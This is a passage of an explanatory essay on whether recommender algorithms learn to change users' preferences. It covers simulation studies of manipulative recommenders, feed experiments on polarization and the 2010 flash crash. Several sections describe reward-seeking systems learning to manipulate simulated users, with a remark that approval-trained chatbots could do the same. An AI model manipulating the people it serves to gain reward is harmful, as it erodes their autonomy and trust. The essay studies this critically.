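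The example assumes that users never respond to being pushed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who notice their opinions drifting and click less. In their model, an opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After each click, it becomes a weighted average of the person's original opinion, their current opinion and the position of the item. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, someone who starts at −1 and clicks on every item the platform offers at +1 ends up at about −0.14. Someone who gradually stops clicking returns to −1, because the model assumes that people move back towards their original opinion whenever they stop clicking. If users did behave like this, a platform would lose clicks by trying to change their opinions.

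### How selection can reward influence without planning

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that myopic training, which sets *γ* to zero, can fail to stop a recommender from learning to influence users. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the software would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. Myopic training normally keeps the incentive to influence users hidden, because it never connects an action with its later effects. A change in the training procedure can reveal the incentive even if the target stays the same.

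One test uses a very simple game that a program plays against its own past self. In each round the program either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately and gains a whole point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its score in the current round should defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over time and so were copied more often. This happened even when the copying took place after every round, because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is benefiting from that when selection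 happens. Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes failed even without copying, cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with *γ* set to zero.

The same team built a toy news recommender. Showing a simulated user an article always increased that user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Because these shifts were built into the simulation, the experiment could only test whether selecting among recommenders through population-based training made them larger. With this training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, recommenders trained this way shifted users less than ordinary ones did.

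A company's tests of new feed versions are also a form of selection. In the conversion example, a company that ran a six-step test would reject the version that always converts users first, and one that ran a thirty-step test would keep it, though no part of the software plans ahead. This could happen only if some version influenced people by chance and the same people stayed with it long enough for the benefit to appear in its own results. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners among different environments, so that the later benefit of one learner's actions went to another. Rotation nearly eliminated the problem in the simple game but did not work well in the news simulation.

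### What recommenders did to simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compares myopic and long-horizon recommenders using simulated users, whose preferences researchers can read directly, unlike those of real users.

Each simulated user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle. All users started near the same point, and their preferences moved towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences lay in certain parts of the circle, so users there were more predictable and better for engagement. This reproduces the condition in Russell's claim.

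To judge the shifts, they needed an estimate of how people's preferences would have changed anyway. They used the preferences users developed with a recommender that chose items at random, and called these preferences "natural". They then scored the items users had chosen in three ways, by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and their natural preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
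|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got about 31% more engagement than the myopic one by concentrating users in one region of the circle. The items those users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly, so removing the long-term incentive to change users' preferences doesn't prevent a recommender from changing them.

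Adding the initial and natural scores to the long-horizon recommender's target kept users much closer to both baselines. It also reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but it would probably matter to a company paid by advertisers.

The natural baseline is also debatable. A random feed influences people too, and someone may be glad that a good recommender gave them a taste for chamber music. The researchers accept that their method will penalize some harmless shifts. They chose it because it requires only a list of changes that seem safe, not a full theory of which changes are good. They also trained a model to predict preference shifts from records of what users saw and chose. Ranking the recommenders by its predictions put the penalized one above the unpenalized one, as did ranking them by the users'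 true preferences. A platform could in principle run such a check before releasing a new algorithm.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a political news recommender. It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance each for centrist and right-wing articles. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 0.75.

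The recommender learned a plan with three stages. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user was now keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom no article could polarize. It also used the plan on kinds of user that were absent from its training. This fully counts as a learned strategy because the recommender gave up clicks to change what users wanted.

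However, a crude recommender did about as well by choosing at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative plan even though it had little advantage over a safer one. The result also supports the opposite conclusion, because manipulation gained few extra clicks even in an environment built to reward it, and a real platform's software would have to find such a small gain among millions of items and far more complicated people.

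A recommender can harm users without changing their preferences. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a myopic recommender that chose one video a day for users whose tastes and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, never changed. When given information about both, the recommender got users to finish about 77% of its videos, compared with 46% for a system that always chose what the user would most enjoy. Its users ended up worse off than if they had done something else with their time, while users of the other system ended up better off. So when people regret an evening spent on a feed, the recommender may have exploited weaknesses they already had.

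### What deployed recommenders optimize

Most recommenders in use have been myopic, at least in their main models. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), written by a team mostly at Google, says that practical systems largely predict the immediate response to a recommendation. X's published formula fits this description, but X could still favour recommendations that change what users want if it chose the formula's weights by tracking how often people return over the following weeks.

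*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning system at YouTube that picks candidates from millions of videos and aims to maximize a cumulative reward based on signals such as clicks and watch time. The system learns mainly from records of what earlier recommenders showed and how people responded. Because it would make different choices, training weights each recorded choice by the ratio of the new system's probability of making it to the old system's. A full correction would also include the ratios for every later choice in the sequence, but multiplying so many ratios makes the estimates very unstable, so the system corrects only for the current choice.

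This shortcut limits what the system can learn about influence. The system credits a video with the viewing that followed when earlier recommenders chose the later videos. It can learn that some videos tend to precede heavy viewing, including videos that changed the viewer. It is less suited to finding a new plan in which one video changes the viewer and a different set of later videos takes advantage of that change.

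The improvements that Chen and colleagues tested also don't show that planning ahead helped, because all of them could benefit a system that looks only one step ahead. They were the correction for old data, a second correction for showing several videos at once, and deliberate exploration of less certain choices.

Ie and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing a long-horizon system with the existing myopic one on YouTube's homepage. Engagement was higher with the long-horizon system, which estimated how much engagement would follow each video if the existing recommender took over afterwards. The gain suggests that later effects matter, but those effects need not be changes in preference. The researchers mention probing a user's interests as a reason to accept fewer clicks now. Showing someone an unfamiliar kind of video can reveal a taste they already had, which improves later recommendations.

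Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send people notifications on their phones. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) reported in *Horizon* that the company had previously scored notifications with a weighted sum of predicted responses, much as X scores posts. The new system estimated the long-term value of sending each notification and of dropping it, and sent it if the value of sending was higher by a large enough margin. The system's reward increased with activity on Facebook and decreased slightly with each notification. Facebook retrained it daily on tens of millions of examples, and it produced significantly more activity than the old system.

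This system is rewarded for engagement over a long horizon, so it would earn more reward by making people more attached to Facebook, if notifications can do that. But it can only send or withhold a message, which leaves little scope for changing anyone's politics. The extra activity may also come from better timing. Gauci and colleagues describe a tool that checks whether reinforcement learning suits a problem by testing whether actions change some recorded feature of the situation that in turn predicts reward. An incentive to influence users requires such a link, but the feature could be either a person's growing habit of checking the app or the number of notifications they have already had that day.

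Newer disclosures do not show a general move to long-horizon systems. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) wrote that companies still typically use short-term targets to train the models that gather candidate items. They added that OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed systems often described as reinforcement learning, learn to agree with a ranking model rather than to maximize long-term reward.

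Their own music recommender does look ahead, maximizing likes and listening time over a whole session. With *γ* at 0.9, a like ten tracks later counts for about a third as much as one now. The recommender also keeps more of the later corrections than YouTube's system did. In a further version, the software simulates how the listener would respond to several possible sequences of tracks and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Of the published designs, this version comes closest to the planner in Russell's argument, but the team tested it only on recorded data and simulated responses, not on real listeners.

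### Why changing people may not pay

Even if the theory of the incentive is right, current feeds may not have learned to change what users want. People are hard to change, their clicks are noisy, and a recommender can improve a great deal just by matching items better to existing tastes. Any benefit from changing people might be too small to learn from among these larger effects.

The conversion example shows that the small size of the later benefit is a stronger part of this objection than the noise. A 0.2 chance of changing someone's outlook with a single post is unrealistically high, so suppose the chance is 0.002. Over 30 steps, showing the converting item once then loses 0.2 clicks immediately and gains about 0.017 clicks later. An experiment with about 190,000 users in each of two groups could detect a gain of that size, and the biggest platforms have billions of users, so noise alone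 would not hide it from them. But the loss is more than ten times the gain, so even a perfectly informed optimizer would not show the item. It would need to look about 335 steps ahead before the first attempt gained more clicks than it lost. With *γ* at 0.9 and no fixed end, the later gain is only about 0.005 clicks.

An incentive can also be present for years without the software learning to act on it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that learning algorithms need a lot of data, depend heavily on their settings, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that they have done so.

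The objection is weaker if the influential item is already attractive. If moderates clicked on the converting item 50% of the time, showing it would lose no clicks, and even a tiny later benefit would be reason enough to show it. If they clicked on it 60% of the time, a myopic system would show it constantly. Users might change just as much, but the change would be accidental. A learned strategy makes a difference only if the influential item does slightly worse than the alternatives now and leads to enough gains later to make up for it.

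Political content may well be in the accidental category. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* suggested asking whether training would select the same model if extreme content did not make people's views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, a finding that a feed makes people more extreme would confirm a harm but not Russell's explanation for it.

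### What would show a learned strategy

Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting its influence if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect preferences. In a simulation, researchers can test for this by switching that effect off and training again. They can't switch it off on a real platform, but a company could approximate the test fairly closely. It could train a myopic and a long-horizon version on the same data, assign users to them at random for several months, and look for items that only the long-horizon version shows despite their low immediate appeal. Afterwards, it would show both groups the same randomly chosen items. If the groups' choices differed, the versions had changed what people wanted or knew, and survey questions could help distinguish the two. If their choices were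 the same, the long-horizon version had probably just been learning about its users.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a live recommender has learned to change what its users want. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the degree of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Engagement figures from YouTube and Facebook can't settle the matter, because engagement rises whether a system has found better matches or changed the person. The incentive to change users follows mathematically when a system optimizes far enough ahead and can change them easily enough, and simulated recommenders have learned to act on it. Russell's claim that live feeds have learned this strategy remains a hypothesis. Field experiments that measure changes in attitude can show that a feed influences people, but not why its software chose the items.

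Whether influence is accidental or a learned strategy affects what we can infer from feeds about more capable systems. Accidental influence depends on which items happen to be popular, so a better optimizer might produce more or less of it. Learned strategies should become more common as optimizers improve, since better optimizers can look further ahead and find smaller advantages. Krueger and colleagues saw a hint of this when only their more accurate recommenders produced extra shift. The incentive can also arise outside feeds, in any long-horizon system whose reward comes from people it can influence, which could include a chatbot trained on its users' approval.

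## What field experiments on social media feeds have measured

Researchers test whether a feed changes the people who see it by altering the feeds of a randomly chosen group, leaving a control group's feeds alone, and asking both groups the same questions. They have most often asked about affective polarization, which is how much people like their own political party and dislike the other one. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

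These experiments test the claim that feeds have already done great harm to society, which is an assumption in popular versions of the argument about AI.

### The 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports on one that gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. On Facebook, this raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut the share of uncivil content by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). These users also spent much less time on both platforms, but their affective polarization,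 polarization on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly. Another experiment in the series removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and also found no effect on polarization.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested with 23,377 participants whether feeds polarize people by surrounding them with like-minded content. For three months, the treated group got 36.2% of its content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, compared with 53.7% in the control group. There was no detectable change in any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Within its sample, the experiment could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as about 0.02 standard deviations.

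Part of the explanation may be that politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook. The treated group saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day than the control group, and if about 7% of those were political, the difference was only three or four political posts. Nyhan and colleagues add that persuasion is difficult, especially during a heated election when people hear about politics everywhere. Participants also interacted more often with the like-minded posts they still saw, which worked against the change.

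However, many participants had already used Facebook for years, and the experiment could not detect any effects of that earlier use. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced exposure to like-minded sources, and increasing it might have a larger effect.

Some critics distrust the whole series because of Meta's involvement, although the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed and assessed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous, but Iyer quotes him as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

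In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) disputed the control group in the chronological experiment. They pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the study, to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In separate data from Meta, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment. The ranked feed may therefore have looked better than the chronological one partly because of these changes.

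A rough calculation suggests that this correction reduces the ranked feed's advantage without removing it. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 if the chronological feed's share is set to 100. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the figure under Facebook's normal ranking would have been about 78. The changes came in the later part of the experiment, which suggests a figure nearer 59, but a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of their effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently.

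No similar calculation is possible for attitudes. The experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranking that Meta had temporarily made safer, so it is weaker evidence about the ranking Meta normally used. This is less of a problem for the like-minded experiment, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected both.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

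In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had used the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the ranked feed. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept their old feed.

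| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

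All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. An index of all the policy and current-events questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction when people switched the ranking on. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from that group would be more conservative than a random person from its comparison group about 53% of the time. Affective polarization, party allegiance and well-being did not change significantly in either comparison.

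The accounts people follow can explain why the effect went only one way. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. Some people who switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists whose posts it showed them. By the end of the experiment, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched it on. People who turn the ranking off still follow the same accounts, so they keep seeing posts from them. Most people who had used the ranking before the experiment had presumably already chosen whom to follow under its influence.

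The same mechanism could have operated on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. People who had used a ranked feed for years might have kept the views they formed and the accounts they followed because of it, in which case removing the ranking would show little of its earlier effect.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who hadn't. They were older and more educated on average, and they had changed a default setting. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure and the asymmetry remained, but some unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one. The switching-off comparison had about three times as many participants as the other, so a lack of data is not a good explanation.

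A change in political views is not automatically a harm, and the experiment can't show whether anyone intended it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the ranking promoted whatever was engaging, which at that time and place happened to be more conservative. If so, the influence would be accidental in the sense used earlier. Gauthier and colleagues also consider it possible that the effects depend on what a platform's owner prefers. Republicans and independents appeared to account for the change, while Democrats' views barely moved, so the ranking seems to have pushed people further in a direction they already leaned without converting opponents.

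### Changing what the ranking favours

A chronological feed is only one alternative to ranking by engagement, and the Facebook results suggest that it has its own faults. Keeping the ranking but changing what it favours tests the wrong-target claim more directly.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as polarizing if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and about a tenth of the posts people saw did. In one experiment with 727 participants, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed and cut exposure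 to them by 91%. In another with 529 participants, it inserted extra ones and raised exposure by 23%.

After a week, people who had seen fewer polarizing posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The anger people reported while scrolling fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale with less exposure and rose by about 5 with more, but surveys after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. The small increase in exposure had about as much effect as the large cut, which fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding such material has a larger effect than removing it. But the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The true effect of the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.8 degrees.

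This is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile and that a ranking can control how many of them people see. The evidence linking these posts to engagement is weaker. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but polarizing political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting politics in general. Removing the polarizing posts also had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and reposted, so X may have gained little by showing them.

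*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest experiment of this kind. It tested five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 US election, on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. Two promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two more replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. The fifth added stories from reliable news organizations with a range of political leanings.

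Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change for any one person. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The researchers compare this to the long-term rise in American polarization, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year, making the reduction equivalent to about two and a half years of that rise.

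The polarization result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the size of the change is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Many participants skipped the later surveys, and the last one drew only 3,739 responses, although the people who left did not differ measurably from those who stayed.

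The replacement rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. If X's own ranking had already been maximizing time spent, no replacement could have increased it. X was therefore either pursuing something else or making a mistake that reduced time spent as well as adding to polarization. For X at least, this weakens the idea that a feed has to be polarizing to be profitable.

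However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The experiment found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy towards the other side or support for partisan violence. This suggests that a ranking can bring a feed closer to what society might want while making it slightly worse for its users.

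### Leaving the platform altogether

Deactivation studies, in which participants stop using a platform completely, can detect any harm that all feed rankings cause equally, which comparisons between rankings would miss. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) had people deactivate Facebook for about a month in 2018 and found that they became less politically polarized. In a similar experiment before the 2020 election, part of the Meta series, leaving Facebook slightly reduced reported support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

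The 2020 experiment also measured mood. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) reported that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. The American magazine *Reason* (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools several Facebook studies, including a French one from 2022, and puts the gain in well-being from leaving at 0.05 standard deviations. If well-being followed a bell curve, a random person who had left would be happier than a random person who had stayed in about 51% of pairs.

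The effect may be larger in some groups than this small average. In the 2020 study, the Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. Deactivation is also poor evidence about ranking, because people who leave Facebook lose their messages, groups and friends' news along with the algorithm. They also leave while everyone they know stays, and being the only teenager in a class without Instagram is different from being in a class where everyone has quit.

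### Whether the loop between feed and user runs away

Critics of social media feeds often describe a spiral in which someone clicks on a partisan post, the ranking algorithm counts the click as interest and shows more such posts, and the person clicks on those too. Whether the spiral grows without limit depends on the loop gain, the share of each change that feeds back into the next round.

Researchers have looked for such spirals on YouTube with simulated users, which are programs that watch chosen videos, follow the recommendations and record where they lead. According to Gauthier and colleagues, research on YouTube and Google Search has found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see ever more of what they already agree with. Simulated users can show what a recommender offers, but not how people's opinions and choices respond to it, because they have no opinions and click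 only on what they were programmed to click on. Stray and colleagues describe laboratory studies that put real people on imitation platforms as inconclusive.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied the loop with real people and a ranking that responded to their choices. Participants chose from a list of news articles and could "highlight" the one they clicked on, much like liking or sharing it. A click added 1 to an article's popularity and a highlighted click added 1 + *η*, where *η* is the reward for active engagement. To personalize the ranking by political side, the weight of clicks from outside a reader's group was multiplied by 1 − *λ*. When *λ* was 1, left-wing readers' lists depended only on what other left-wing readers did.

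People with more extreme views highlighted articles more often, so a higher *η* gives them more influence on the ranking. Suppose, as an invented example, that a left-wing group has eight moderates, who highlight 5% of what they click on, and two people with extreme views, who highlight 20%. When *η* is 0, the two supply 20% of the popularity used to rank the group's list. When *η* is 100, a moderate's click adds 6 points on average and an extreme reader's click adds 21, so the two supply 42 of every 90 points, or 47%. Articles they like move up the list, and moderates then click on them more because people tend to click on whatever is near the top.

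In the experiment, a ranking with strong personalization and a large engagement reward led people to more extreme articles than a neutral ranking did, and the two sides' reading moved further apart. In simulations, the extremity of the articles and the gap between the sides both rose at first, then levelled off within about 250 readers. The levelling off was partly inevitable because the set of articles was fixed and the simulated readers' views never changed. The experiment measured what people read but didn't measure what they came to believe.

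Comparing the two reranking experiments gives some evidence about whether the effect on attitudes keeps growing. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of about 2 degrees after one week. At that rate, the change would have reached about 25 degrees after twelve weeks. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted much longer than twelve weeks and found a change of 1.5 degrees. The two studies used different rankings and slightly different measures, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with an effect that keeps growing. The feedback loop seems to settle when one person's feed changes and the rest of the platform stays the same.

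### What these experiments cannot detect

Holding the rest of the platform constant makes the comparison fair, but it also hides any effect that ranking has on everyone at once. The most important of these is probably its effect on what creators write. As in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, both feeds contain posts that creators wrote to suit the ranking. Suppose that outrageous posts of this kind have made every reader 5 degrees colder towards the other party, and that seeing them in ranked order adds 1 degree more. The experiment would measure only the additional 1 degree. A few thousand altered feeds are also too few for any creator to notice, so creators have no reason to change what they write during the experiment.

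Participants' friends pose a similar problem, because someone with a chronological feed still sees posts by friends whose feeds an algorithm ranks. Stray and colleagues expect that applying a better ranking to a whole platform would have a larger effect than their experiment did, because less polarized people share less polarizing content and because most social media use happens on phones, which their extension could not reach. By the formula for loop gain, a direct effect of 1.5 degrees would become 3 if half of each change came back through other people's posts, and 15 if nine-tenths did. Nobody has measured that share for a whole platform, and some people might react against a calmer feed by posting more provocatively.

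Experiments are worst at detecting rare disasters. If a feed gravely harmed one user in 100,000, a platform with two billion users would have 20,000 victims, but an experiment the size of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would have only about a 9% chance of including even one. When the harm is to a whole country, researchers have no separate individuals to compare, and they can't ethically create the conditions for such harm. Nyhan and colleagues had agreed to stop their experiment before the election if it affected participants' welfare much more than expected.

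Myanmar is the most serious case. In 2017 the country's army attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, killing thousands and driving more than 700,000 abroad. Amnesty International concluded that Facebook had failed to stop the spread of hatred against the Rohingya and that its algorithms had sometimes promoted it. Only the promotion is evidence about optimizing for engagement, because a chronological feed with nobody to remove incitement would also have failed to stop the spread. Without a control group, nobody can measure how much the promotion added to the army's campaign. But a slight increase in hatred could do much more damage in a country where organized violence is already possible, so small average effects among American adults are hardly reassuring about such a country.

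### How Rohin Shah's criticism has held up

Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 post, which proposed recommenders as practice for aligning general AI, opened by claiming that recommenders harm relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalize people politically. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the evidence for this consisted of four links. Two were to news articles, one was to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and one was to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, where the cause could just as easily have been email. Shah said he was unconvinced either way about whether recommenders were harmful. Vendrov replied that he had come to the same view over the past year, and the post's October 2021 correction credits Shah.

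Shah's criticism is now out of date in one respect. Randomized experiments have since shown that X's ranking changed some people's political views in 2023, and that the number of hostile posts in a feed affects how people feel about their opponents. He is still mostly right about the larger harms. None of these experiments found that a ranking changed people's party or made them more willing to support violence, and none tested the claims about relationships or cognitive capacity. The effects on mood are small and may have little to do with ranking. Misinformation also looks less important than many critics assumed. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* describes false political content as a tiny part of social media and as something Americans rarely share.

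Shah also argued that without a clearly identified problem, nobody could be confident that changing a recommender would do more good than harm. The experiments provide some support for this. Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content, and the rankings that reduced polarization made users' experience slightly worse.

The experiments establish that changing only what a ranking favours can change how people feel about their opponents, though the measured effect is only a degree or two on a scale of a hundred. For the argument about AI, this is the kind of specific causal evidence that the wrong-target claim needs. The experiments do not establish that feeds have done society great harm. That claim has much weaker support, and has to rely on cases like Myanmar or on effects that nobody has yet measured.

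## How interacting trading algorithms produce a flash crash

Researchers can't change one trading program and leave the rest of the market alone, as they can with one person's feed, because each program's trades change the prices that all the others react to. Evidence for the runaway claim, that harmless programs can become harmful together, therefore comes mostly from simulations and from reconstructions of particular events. The best documented of these events is the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

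### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account of the crash that September. Economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) recalled in *Crash Cart*, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

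At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, named by Daly in *The Telltale Trade* as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the regulators, the company had made a sale of this size within the past year, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

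High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms hold positions only briefly, and by 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts and begun to sell. Other traders bought the falling futures and sold the equivalent shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 because they were mostly trading the same contracts among themselves. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

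The selling program counted this activity as volume. Suppose that each contract it sold changed hands *k* times. Volume then rose by *k* contracts, and the program responded by selling another 0.09*k* contracts. This is a feedback loop with a gain of 0.09*k*, which reaches 1 when each contract changes hands about 11 times. Nobody has published the true value of *k*, but Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) report in *The Flash Crash* that trading volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program that sells in proportion to volume would sell nearly eight times as fast in such a market.

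By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Automatic controls at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed. After falling 5.1% in 13 minutes, it rose 6.4% in the next 23.

Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because prices were moving so sharply, which left few buyers. Small investors had left "stop-loss" orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a chosen level, and these now went through at whatever price anyone was still offering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny or less. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges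 later cancelled those 20,000 trades.

### The dispute over the cause

In the official account, the fund company's sale comes first but is not the only cause. Chilton summed it up as "no one culprit". But in a survey that June, more than 80% of American retail advisers had already named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined this suspicion using records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. According to slides for a talk on *The Flash Crash*, these traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three previous days. When a price is about to fall, they quickly sell to the last buyers at the old price, then offer to sell at the next price down. In a calm market, this makes the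 price fall a few milliseconds sooner. When almost everyone is selling, it uses up the few buy orders that slower traders are relying on.

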